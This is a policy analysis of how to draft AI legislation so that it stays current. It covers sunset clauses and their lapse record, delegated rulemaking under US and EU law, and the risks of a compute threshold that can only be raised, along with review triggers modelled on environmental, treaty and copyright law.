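| Law | Deadlines | Renewed with substantial changes | Renewed much as before | Lapsed without a lasting renewal for over two years, or none yet |
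|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet tax ban | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Limit on spacecraft safety rules | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Section 215 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Section 702 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Spectrum auctions | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity information sharing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 5 | 13 | 4 |

Real review happened in about a quarter of cases, and four of those five cases involved surveillance powers. These powers had organised critics in both parties and an executive that wanted renewal badly enough to accept limits. The tax ban and the spacecraft limit had organised beneficiaries and weaker opposition, and Congress extended them with few changes. Deciding which changes are substantial takes judgment, and a stricter reader would move one or two of the five into the next column.

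All four lapses came after 2019. Congress had no lapse of this kind at the 16 earlier deadlines, but it has let the law lapse at four of the six since. The laws are not a random sample, and the cyber and spectrum laws attract attention partly because they lapsed, so two-thirds is surely too high as a forecast. The recent rate still matters when deciding whether a law should have an end date at all. In the earlier example of an audit duty, the end date stopped being worthwhile once Congress failed to renew more than about 26% of useful duties. The failure rate over the whole record is 18%, which is below that threshold, but the recent rate is far above it.

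A lapse of section 702 did much less damage than a lapse of the auction power, because section 702 had a savings clause that covered work in progress, while the auction law did not cover T-Mobile's licences. Drafters can do little to make Congress vote on time, but they can decide what happens to the people affected if a law lapses.

### Choosing the date and a wind-down period

The cyber law's end date, 30 September, was a poor choice because Congress is usually fighting over the budget then. Once a funding bill had extended the law, its later end dates followed the funding dates, and it has lapsed in both shutdowns since. A spring end date in a year without a federal election keeps renewal away from budget fights and election campaigns.

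Staggering expiry dates also helps. The Patriot Act's expiring provisions all came up for renewal together in 2005, which left little time to examine any one of them. Texas staggers its agencies' expiry dates so that its commission's staff can study a manageable number at a time. Staggering is a mistake, though, when one provision was offered in exchange for another, as with the federal duties and the pre-emption in the June draft.

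An automatic extension keeps a law from lapsing just because the legislature is late to renew it. US education law extends expiring programmes for one year if Congress has not acted. But legislators can easily ignore a deadline that has no consequence. Congress was due to renew the No Child Left Behind Act after 2007, but funded it year by year until replacing it in December 2015.

A federal drafter can't solve this by extending the law only if neither chamber has voted against it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber can't change people's legal position by its own vote, and such a clause would probably fall to the same objection. It is safer to let the law wind down in stages, as section 702 is doing, so that existing arrangements continue while new ones stop:

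> Section 112 expires on 30 April 2031. For six months after that date, it continues to apply to each developer that was subject to it on that date, but the Secretary may not license new auditors or make new rules under it.

Both sides then have a reason to finish. Safety groups would see the duty shrinking as new developers escaped it, and existing developers would dislike having a duty that newer rivals did not. Six months is probably enough. Section 702's nine months ran past an election and led to a dispute over which Congress should decide.

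### Getting a vote, with evidence

Unrelated demands stopped the House's three-year renewal of section 702 and have helped stall the cyber law. A fixed voting timetable can keep such demands out of a renewal. Congress has used one for trade agreements. Each chamber votes yes or no by a deadline, with limited debate and no amendments, so a filibuster can't block the agreement. An AI law could require the responsible committees to report a renewal bill six months before expiry and each chamber to vote within the next 60 days.

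The timetable could allow only amendments on the same subject. Banning all amendments would go too far, because the best renewals changed the law. A same-subject rule would have kept the digital currency ban out of the section 702 bill but still allowed the warrant amendment. The timetable would also prevent opponents of the law from blocking renewal with 41 votes, and they may refuse to pass the original bill on those terms. As with the Medicare payment board, a timetable works only while the majority is willing to follow it.

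Members also need the evidence before the bill is written. In April 2026 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the surveillance court's March order on section 702 within 15 days. In early December it was still secret, so members voted at least four times on renewing the programme without the public being able to read the court's latest findings. In 2020 the evidence on section 215's phone records programme came out only about three weeks before the deadline. A federal privacy board had found that the programme cost $100 million over four years and twice produced information the FBI did not already have.

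A GAO evaluation due a year before an AI law expires would leave time for hearings. The statute should also require a version, with trade secrets removed, that every member of Congress and the public can read. Otherwise, company audit reports could stay as closely held as the 2011 description of section 215. The evaluation also has to cover the expiry date itself. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a November 2026 GAO report on AI and cybersecurity recorded that experts wanted a long-term renewal of the cyber law but did not mention that the law had already lapsed twice.

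### Protecting people who keep to an expired law

A savings clause that covers only audits already under way would not help an auditor who starts work during a lapse, even one that everyone expects to be short. The cyber law has the same gap. It protects only sharing that happened before expiry, so a careful company stops sharing on the first day of a lapse, even though the public would benefit if it continued. Congress can restore protection retroactively, as it did with the internet tax ban, but a company's lawyers must advise it before they know whether Congress will.

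The statute can settle this in advance by offering protection to anyone who keeps following the old rules:

> An auditor that begins an audit within 12 months after section 112 expires, and carries it out as that section required, has the immunity that section gave. Reports on the audit have the confidentiality that section gave.

An auditor who ignores the old standards gets no immunity, so the clause protects only conduct that Congress had already approved. But a person harmed by a negligent audit during those 12 months could not sue. A drafter who thinks the original immunity was too generous should protect only the confidentiality of the reports.

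The law needs a separate sentence for licences and permits. If section 112 expires after the Commerce Department has accepted an auditor's application and fee but before it has issued the licence, the auditor will be in the same position as T-Mobile in March 2023. That sentence should let the department finish any application it received before expiry, so that Congress does not have to pass another act.

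## Giving an agency power to update the law

A sunset clause returns the job of updating a law to the legislature, and Congress has often been late to do it. Delegated rulemaking gives that job to an agency. The agency can change a numerical threshold without 60 votes in the Senate, but its procedures are slow, courts can strike down its decisions, and the next administration can reverse them.

### From a statute to a binding rule

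A US federal agency can make binding rules only where a statute authorizes it to. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual steps for making them, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would apply those steps to every rule its new AI office writes.

1. The agency drafts a proposal. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews the draft, normally for up to 90 days.
2. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days.
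3. Staff read the comments and revise the rule. The agency has to answer the important objections in writing, and the White House office reviews the result.
4. The agency publishes the final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later for a major one.
5. Congress can cancel the rule by simple majorities with no filibuster, although the president can veto the cancellation. People the rule harms can sue, and a court can throw it out if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a step or reasoned badly.

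If Congress cancels a rule, the agency also cannot issue one that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it. If Congress cancelled a rule lowering a computation threshold, the agency might never be able to lower that threshold.

The July bill gives the new office 180 days to finish three sets of rules: minimum contents for safety frameworks, licensing of outside auditors, and tests for when a changed model or framework counts as substantially different. Two 90-day White House reviews and a 60-day comment period would take 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rules. Reviews often finish early, and an agency can skip the comment period for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly.

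The office would also have to be set up before it could update the law. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position of the office's head, an under secretary of commerce, in one line of the definitions. The bill provides no budget and no special hiring power. The commerce secretary would choose the under secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries.

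In the EU, a law can let the Commission adopt delegated acts, which add to the law or amend its "non-essential elements". The law must state the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. The act takes effect if neither objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more. Objecting takes the votes of 361 of Parliament's 720 members or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, and neither body can rewrite the act.

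Parliament or the Council can also take the power back at any time. Otherwise it lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews for another five unless one of them opposes the renewal. Under a US sunset clause, by contrast, the power ends if Congress does nothing. Congress can't copy the objection procedure, because *Chadha* bars a single chamber from cancelling an executive decision.

EU courts check delegated acts against the parent law. In 2013 the Commission adopted energy labels for vacuum cleaners, based on tests of machines with empty dust containers. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, argued that the parent law required tests close to normal use. The EU's General Court agreed and annulled the labels in 2018, so a technical standard that delegation had produced quickly took five years to correct.

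### What the grant has to specify

Under *Chevron* (1984), US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court accepted that Congress can still give an agency discretion in the statute, by letting it define a term, fill in details or apply a flexible standard such as "appropriate". The judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits and gave sensible reasons.

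Drafters could once leave "frontier model" vague and expect courts to accept the agency's interpretation. Now the statute should say that the under secretary may define the term by regulation. Otherwise the first judge to hear a case may settle the definition, and only Congress or a higher court could change it.

The Constitution also limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over, and the test is whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was the latest large challenge to that test. It concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, schools and others. Telecoms companies pay into the fund, and the FCC sets how much. The challengers argued that Congress had handed over the power to tax with only vague aspirations to guide the agency. The FCC replied that the statute listed six principles,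 named who must pay and said what the money was for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

The FCC won by six votes to three. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) restated that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the decision relied heavily on the word "sufficient." The FCC could collect only what was sufficient to support the service, which the Court read as both a floor and a ceiling on the amount.

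The July bill's wording on thresholds would probably pass this test. The under secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. This standard also sets both a floor and a ceiling. The bill lists factors to consider, including gains in training efficiency, inflation and the cost of developing models.

Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* notes that the Court also allowed a private company to do the fund's calculations, because the FCC has the final say on the rates. An AI law could likewise ask an industry body to recommend a new threshold or test. Making whatever the body publishes binding without an official decision would be much riskier.

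The Yale Journal on Regulation's commentary on the case suggests that the Court is losing interest in stricter limits on delegation because *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine already limit agencies' power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance. Because of this doctrine, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that Congress will have to pass a new law before an agency can require approval for AI models.

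The Court has since limited the president in a similar way. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) it ruled that a 1977 emergency law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Under either approach, a drafter who wants to delegate a large power should name it in the text.

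According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Because the draft states this power explicitly instead of relying on a vague phrase, a challenger would more likely argue that the law doesn't tell the Center how fast is too fast. Drafters would therefore need to define the law's aim and the factors the Center should weigh as carefully as the power itself.

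### How long rules take

Mark and Scher think ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The Government Accountability Office found in a 2009 report that the 16 federal rules it followed took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average.

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity gave the best-known explanation of why agencies are slow to update their rules. He argued that courts, presidents and Congress had each added requirements until rulemaking "ossified". Agencies spent years building a record that could survive a lawsuit, left outdated rules alone, or regulated by other means. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had already described this at the US car safety regulator, which turned from writing standards to ordering recalls after defeats in court. The 1989 asbestos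 ban, most of which a court overturned, fits the same pattern.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this thesis in two studies. The first, published in 2010, covered federal rules from 1983 to 2006. It found that the extra procedures did not generally stop agencies from issuing rules or slow them much, and that some procedures were associated with faster completion. The second, published in 2012, found that the Interior Department kept issuing many rules fairly quickly from 1950 to 1990. Richard Pierce, an administrative law professor, replied that most Interior rules had small stakes, while the thesis was about the few that cost industries a great deal.

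Both sides could be right, because a typical rule is routine and the rules people complain about are not. The Yackees' data also leave out rules that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose in court. A new computation threshold has features of both types. It is one number, and the statute already sets the criteria for it, so the record could be short. But lowering the threshold could extend the law to companies with the money to fight the change, and I expect that to take longer than raising it, which few companies would oppose.

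### Net neutrality, 2005 to 2025

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block, slow down or charge extra for particular websites and services. The FCC's power to enforce it depended on two definitions in a 1996 statute. The FCC could regulate broadband providers much as it regulated phone companies if broadband was a "telecommunications service", but it had far less power over them if broadband was an "information service". Congress wrote those definitions when most people reached the internet by dialling up over a phone line.

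In 2005 the Supreme Court held that the statute was ambiguous and accepted the FCC's choice of "information service" for cable broadband. The FCC then put phone-line broadband in the same category and published four nonbinding open-internet principles. It tried to enforce them against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing traffic, but lost in court in 2010. It wrote binding rules that December, and in January 2014 a court struck down the main ones because the FCC could not treat information services like phone companies.

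In February 2015 the FCC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans, moved broadband into the stricter category and adopted stronger rules. In December 2017 three Republicans outvoted two Democrats and moved it back. The same appeals court upheld the first decision in 2016 and most of the second in 2019, because *Chevron* required it to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In April 2024 a new Democratic majority restored the 2015 approach by another 3–2 vote.

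A different appeals court suspended the rules before they took effect, then struck them down on 2 January 2025, citing *Loper Bright*. The judges interpreted the 1996 definitions themselves and decided that broadband is an information service. The groups defending the rules chose not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

Over 20 years, Congress never settled the question, and the answer changed with the party that held the White House. The agency also faced an all-or-nothing choice about whether a whole industry fell under a body of law. An agency that can only adjust a number between two limits has less room to change policy.

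*Loper Bright* prevents this kind of reversal, but it also locks in one court's reading of a 1996 text. It doesn't prevent reversals where a statute explicitly gives the agency a choice. An agency with the power to set a computation threshold could change the number under every president. The main check is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court required an agency to give good reasons for scrapping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. Agencies can usually find reasons, but they need time to do so and a record to support them.

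### Whether the reversals reduced investment

The FCC justified the 2017 repeal partly by saying the 2015 rules had reduced investment. It relied on work by the economist Hal Singer, who found that capital spending by the 12 largest providers fell 5.6% between 2014 and 2016. Free Press, a group that supports net neutrality, reported that spending by listed providers was about 5% higher in the two years after the 2015 vote than in the two years before.

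They disagreed partly about what to count. Singer left out AT&T's spending in Mexico and on satellite television, and the phones that Sprint leased to customers, since none of these is American broadband. Those exclusions seem reasonable, but a simple before-and-after comparison still can't show what the providers would have spent without the rules, because large network upgrades come in waves.

Two later studies tried to estimate this and also disagreed. Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues compared 32 rich countries from 2003 to 2019 and found that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre networks by 22 to 25%. Christopher Hooton, a former chief economist of a trade group for internet companies, found that neither the 2010 nor the 2015 US rules affected investment. The international study could compare countries that adopted rules at different times, but "net neutrality" covers both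 strict and mild rules, and those countries were also changing other telecoms policies.

None of this work measures whether providers invest less when the rules keep changing, which is what a drafter weighing delegation needs to know. It measures only whether they invest less under the rules. Barradale and Chen faced the same problem with the wind tax credit, and nobody seems to have solved it for broadband. Providers might also have ignored the reversals, since they would need faster networks under either regime. The reversals certainly caused 20 years of legal work and left consumers with rules they could not rely on, but these harms are smaller than a loss of investment would be.

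### Four ways to update a computation threshold

The AI laws and bills measure training computation in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The July bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The table compares four ways of changing such a threshold.

| Approach | Starting number | Who can change it | Direction | Minimum delay after the decision |
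|---|---|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER Act bill | 10²⁶ | Under secretary of commerce | Up only | 180 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | Normally 3 months, up to 6 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Legislature, after a department's advice | Up or down | Set by the amending law |
| Fixed number, no update clause | Any | Legislature | Up or down | Set by the amending law |

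The July bill requires the under secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. The 180 days' notice gives companies time to adjust, although companies that an increase would exempt from a duty hardly need it. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". Trahan's November summary of the revised bill came out before the full text, according to Targeted News Service, so anyone copying the July clause should check whether the revision still allows only increases.

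The July clause also mistakenly refers to lettered subsections of section 2, such as "subsection (l)", when that section has numbered paragraphs. A court could probably work out the meaning, since l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and paragraph 12 defines a frontier model. More seriously, the bill doesn't specify whether an increase can be undone. If one under secretary raised the threshold to 10²⁷, the next might repeal that regulation and argue that the statutory 10²⁶ had returned. A company would reply that the office may only "increase" the number. The bill could settle this in one sentence by stating whether a later regulation can lower the threshold again.

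The EU threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it doesn't. The Commission must amend the threshold when advances such as better algorithms or hardware make it necessary, and it can add other indicators. It can also designate a single model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are comparable, so a dangerous model that needed little computation could come under the Act without any change to the threshold.

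Article 7 gives the Commission a similar power over the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add a use if it falls within an area the Act already names and poses at least as much risk as the uses on the list. It can remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower overall protection. This makes the list easier to extend than to shorten, as Lazarus wanted for climate rules.

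In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definitions in SB 53. The department has to consider whether a developer could tell in advance if a model would be covered. Its advice isn't binding, and the legislature must pass any amendment as an ordinary bill. That is slower than an agency rule, but it keeps the decision with elected members, and the yearly report makes it harder for them to say they didn't know a change was needed. If a statute sets a fixed number and has no update clause, the legislature can still amend it, but nobody is responsible for telling the legislature when the number is wrong.

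### What a one-way rule does when training gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose that on the day the July bill passes, training a model that could help someone build a biological weapon takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is four times the threshold, so the law covers the model. If the number of operations needed halves every eight months, it falls as follows.

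| Months after enactment | Operations needed | Compared with the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 times |
| 8 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 times |
| 16 | 1 × 10²⁶ | Equal |
| 24 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Half |
| 36 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | About a sixth |

If training such a model takes C operations at the start, the threshold is T and the number of operations needed halves every h months, the law stops covering it after h × log₂(C/T) months. Here that is 8 × 2 = 16 months, or between 10 and 28 months if h ranges from 5 to 14.

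At the two-year review, the under secretary would find that developers could train the dangerous model with half the threshold. The bill's criteria, which mention efficiency gains, would support lowering the threshold, but the under secretary could only keep it or raise it. Raising it to 3 × 10²⁶ to exempt some harmless models would put the dangerous one at a sixth of the new threshold.

There is a case for letting the agency raise the threshold but not lower it. A capability that is alarming in 2027 may be ordinary by 2030, once governments have better defences and many older models offer the same help. The danger might then come only from the largest new models, so the right threshold would be higher. Congress may also reasonably want to keep the decision to lower the threshold for itself, since that would impose duties on more companies.

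Under the July bill, setting the threshold too high does more harm than setting it too low. If it is too low, a small developer above it mainly has to publish a report on each new model. The safety framework and annual audit apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The June draft had applied its $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model below it escapes all of the duties, however rich its developer is. Yet the bill lets the official only raise the threshold, so lowering it would take an act of Congress.

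Allowing decreases would not fix this by itself. If a problem appeared just after one review, the next might be two years away. With a year for rulemaking and 180 days' notice, the lower number would take effect about three and a half years after the problem appeared. If the computation needed halved every eight months, it would have fallen 38-fold by then. The official could start sooner, since two years is only the maximum gap between reviews, but the rulemaking and notice would still take about a year and a half.

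### One-way power in practice

Federal law on household appliances lets the Department of Energy tighten an efficiency standard but not relax one. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the department set a stricter standard for central air conditioners. The Bush administration replaced it with a milder one in 2002. An appeals court ruled in 2004 that the department had no power to weaken the standard, and the stricter version took effect in 2006.

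The clause prevented the kind of swing that net neutrality went through and left manufacturers with a single number to design for. It can also preserve a mistake, because only Congress could relax a standard that turned out to make appliances worse or too expensive. Someone drafting an AI law who still wanted one-way protection would normally let the agency lower a threshold but not raise it.

### Expertise, lobbying and changes of government

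An agency can know more than a legislature about what a given amount of computation can do, but only if it has the staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had recently left the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and doubts that a new office would do better. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* is more hopeful because the bill draws on outside expertise while the Commerce Department sets the criteria for licensing it.

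The bill has a good way to keep that expertise current. Applicants for an auditor's licence must explain how their methods will keep up with changes in the technology, and the under secretary must revoke the licence of an auditor whose methods become obsolete. Tests can then change without a new regulation each time, which is useful because they are the part of the law that goes out of date fastest.

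Outside experts and agencies can both end up serving the companies they check. The Yackees' 2006 study of more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments found that agencies changed final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. That doesn't prove capture, since businesses may simply have sent better information. But if an agency can only raise the number, developers can gain from every review, while safety groups can at best keep it where it is.

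How quickly a new government could reverse an agency's rules depends on who holds the power to update them. At the FCC, a new president has usually needed time to build a majority, and President Biden did not have one until late 2023. The commerce secretary could appoint a new under secretary for AI much sooner. Requiring Senate confirmation and a fixed term for the under secretary would slow a reversal, but a vacancy would then also delay updates.

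### Drafting the power

The risk of swings is easier to accept if the statute limits how far the number can go. A two-way version of the July clause might read:

> The Under Secretary may by regulation raise or lower the threshold in section 2(12), but not below 10²⁵ or above 10²⁷ operations. If models below the threshold present catastrophic risk, the Under Secretary may by order lower it within those limits for up to 12 months, on 30 days' public notice. A regulation raising the threshold takes effect 180 days after publication, and one lowering it takes effect after 60 days.

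The temporary order is modeled on US drug law. Since 1984 the government has been able to put a new drug under the strictest controls on 30 days' notice, for a limited period, while it completes the full procedure. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). For AI, the order would cover the year that rulemaking might take, and it would expire if the official could not justify a permanent change. Unlike the emergency orders in the July bill, it would only extend the ordinary duties to more models and would not stop anyone's work.

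The limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ are guesses. In the example above, the dangerous model would fall below even the lower limit after about three and a half years. Before then, Congress would have to move the limits or measure something other than computation. A power to designate individual models, like the EU's, would help. The statute would need to set criteria for using it, such as the results of specified safety tests, so that a court could see its boundaries.

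The upper limit keeps a hostile official from raising the threshold so high that the law covers no existing model. A fixed limit of 10²⁷ might fail to do this if developers find ways to build their best models with less computation. The drafter could instead cap the threshold at a tenth of the computation used to build the largest model that any developer has reported, so the limit would change with the industry without a vote.

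## Writing review triggers that lead to action

An agency with the power to change a computation threshold may never use it. Officials have other work, and any change will displease someone, so a number that is slightly wrong can stay in force for years without anyone having decided to keep it. A review trigger forces officials to decide, though how well it does so depends largely on what the drafter wrote about missed deadlines.

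### Dates, events and measurements

A date trigger starts a review at fixed intervals, such as every two years for the threshold review in the July FRONTIER Act bill. It is easy to write and hard to dispute, but the interval is a guess about how fast the subject will change.

An event trigger starts a review when something specific happens, such as an accident or a change to a product. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how aviation regulators use one for the tools that engineers rely on to check aircraft software. If a company wants to reuse an approved tool in a new setting, it must show that the new setting is equivalent, or the approval no longer counts. If the tool itself changes, the company must requalify only the parts that the change affects. The company does this work because it holds the evidence and wants the approval. An AI law could similarly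 make an outside audit expire when the developer substantially changes the model. Developers would then be tempted to describe large changes as small ones, so an auditor should decide whether a change is substantial.

The EU's July 2026 amendment added an event trigger to the AI Act. If a national authority suspects a breach involving a system that only the Commission's AI Office supervises, it can send the Office a request with the facts and its reasons. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) gives the Office four months to reply that it will use its powers or to explain why it won't. Nothing happens automatically if the Office misses that deadline. Another part of the amendment requires even less. If the Commission finds that an industry code on labelling AI-generated content is inadequate, it "may" write binding rules.

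A measurement trigger starts a review when a number, such as a test score or a price, crosses a threshold. It can follow the technology more closely than a fixed schedule can, but someone has to take the measurement, and the people affected have a reason to influence the result. Measures also go out of date, as METR's January 2026 task set did by May.

Whichever type a drafter chooses, the clause must specify who has to act, on what evidence, by when, and what happens if they don't. Four older laws differ on these points.

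| Law | Who must act | On what evidence | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Clean Air Act, air-quality standards | EPA | Health studies, with advice from independent scientists | Every five years | The old standard stays |
| Montreal Protocol, ozone-damaging chemicals | Member governments | Reports from expert panels | At least every four years | The existing limits stay |
| US copyright law, digital locks | Librarian of Congress | Petitions and public comments | Every three years | Exemptions end |
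| US hazardous-waste amendments of 1984 | EPA | Studies of treatment methods | Fixed dates up to May 1990 | A strict ban begins |

### Deadlines that courts enforce

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress told the agency to review each limit by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. Staff summarise the research, a committee of seven outside scientists advises, and the agency then publishes a proposal, takes comments and decides. The table gives the years in which the agency finished its reviews for three pollutants.

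| Pollutant | Reviews finished | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14 years |
| Fine particles and soot | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 10 years |
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30 years |

Ten of these 12 gaps were longer than five years, one of them by only about three months. The old limit stays in force during a delay, so the agency loses nothing by being late. But the act lets anyone sue over a missed deadline, and many of the later reviews finished when they did because a judge had set a date. The American Lung Association won an order that led to the 1997 limit on fine particles. A Missouri environmental group sued over lead in 2004, and the resulting 2008 decision cut the limit to a tenth of its 1978 level. For ozone, a judge set a deadline of 1 October 2015, and the EPA signed the new standard that day.

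These lawsuits can force a decision but not a particular result. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that a judge could order the EPA to decide whether to revise its sulphur dioxide limit, but could not order it to revise the limit. An order to decide is still very useful, because the agency has to publish its decision and defend it against the evidence.

An agency can also meet a deadline by doing a less thorough review. In 2018 the EPA disbanded the panel of specialists that advised the committee on particles, and the committee reported that it lacked some of the necessary expertise. The agency kept the existing limit in December 2020. The quick review settled very little, because the next administration reopened the decision within six months and tightened the limit in 2024.

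Lawsuits over late reviews would probably work less well for an AI threshold than for ozone limits. US federal courts hear cases only from plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury. Someone with asthma can show one from ozone, and a developer could show one from having to pay for audits because a threshold is too low. A group that fears a future catastrophe would have a much harder time, so the suits might come mostly from companies that want the threshold raised.

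### Changes that bind without ratification

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To add a chemical to the treaty, governments need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, they can use an adjustment, which binds every member about six months after official notice, without ratification. If they can't reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. So far they have always reached consensus.

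They have made adjustments seven times, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The original treaty would only have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. The 1990 adjustment set 2000 as the date for ending their use, and the 1992 one moved that date to 1996 for developed countries. In 2007 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that had replaced CFCs ten years earlier than planned. The procedure can also loosen limits, as in 2018, when an adjustment slightly widened the permitted remaining uses of those replacements.

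The treaty's latest amendment shows how much time this saves. Governments agreed in October 2016 to add another group of chemicals, and the US Senate did not approve the change until September 2022. The US Clean Air Act also uses the quicker route by requiring the EPA to speed up its own schedule whenever the treaty's schedule speeds up.

The adjustment procedure was only one reason the reviews led to action. Expert panels reported before each review, the ozone hole over Antarctica had alarmed the public, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Adjustments shortened the time between agreeing and acting, which helps only when governments are willing to agree. An equivalent AI law would let an agency change the numbers for kinds of model the law already covers, but leave new kinds to the legislature.

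### Exemptions that end unless someone renews them

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, often even for lawful uses. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, exempts uses that the ban is harming. Each exemption lasts until the next review.

The Librarian has completed nine rounds since 2000. One was nine months late, and the Librarian extended the old exemptions in the meantime. This is a far better record than the EPA's. The Librarian's question is narrower, and the people who rely on an exemption take part each time because they would otherwise lose it. The first round produced two exemptions, and each of the last three produced more than a dozen.

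The burden falls on whoever needs the exemption. From 2006 phone owners could lawfully unlock their handsets to switch networks, but in 2012 the Librarian declined to renew the exemption for new phones. More than 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress restored the exemption by statute. Until 2018 supporters of an exemption had to prove their case again in every round. Since then a short petition has been enough if nobody raises a serious objection, and the Librarian has renewed nearly all the existing exemptions.

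A review can't fix problems that the statute puts outside its scope. The Librarian can let a person break a lock but can't let anyone else sell the tool for doing it, so a farmer may have the right to repair a tractor's software but no practical way to do so. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because the obstacles they described, such as companies closing researchers' accounts, did not come from the ban on breaking locks.

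A default that ends a provision, like a sunset clause, suits an exemption from an AI safety duty much better than the duty itself, because the companies that hold the exemption are organised and will ask for renewal.

### Rules that start by themselves

In 1976 Congress told the EPA to write rules on hazardous waste within 18 months. The main rules came out in 1980, after a lawsuit. By 1984 Congress had lost patience, partly because several senior officials had left the agency the year before in a scandal over its clean-up programme. The 1984 amendments banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground, one group of wastes at a time, on dates written into the statute. Companies could bury a waste after treating it if the EPA had published a treatment standard by that waste's date; otherwise the ban applied. Lawyers call this kind of default a "hammer".

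The bans began in November 1986 with solvents and dioxins, and the last group followed in May 1990. For many wastes in the middle of the schedule, Congress chose a milder "soft hammer", which let companies keep using landfills built to the strictest standards if they certified that no practical treatment existed.

The EPA met the main deadlines. It issued the solvent rule a day before the ban began and the final large rule on the day it was due. Until then, it had left many of the harder wastes to the soft hammer. Waste producers normally gain from a late rule, but here they faced a ban that many could not have complied with, so they wanted the agency to finish.

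Another part of the same law suggests that the hammer made the difference. The 1984 amendments also required companies to clean up old leaks at their waste sites, but set no automatic penalty if the EPA failed to write detailed rules. The agency proposed those rules in 1990 and withdrew most of them in 1999.

The agency's speed led to legal problems. In 1989 a court sent part of the solvent rule back because the agency had not explained it properly, and in 1992 a court struck down parts of the 1990 rule.

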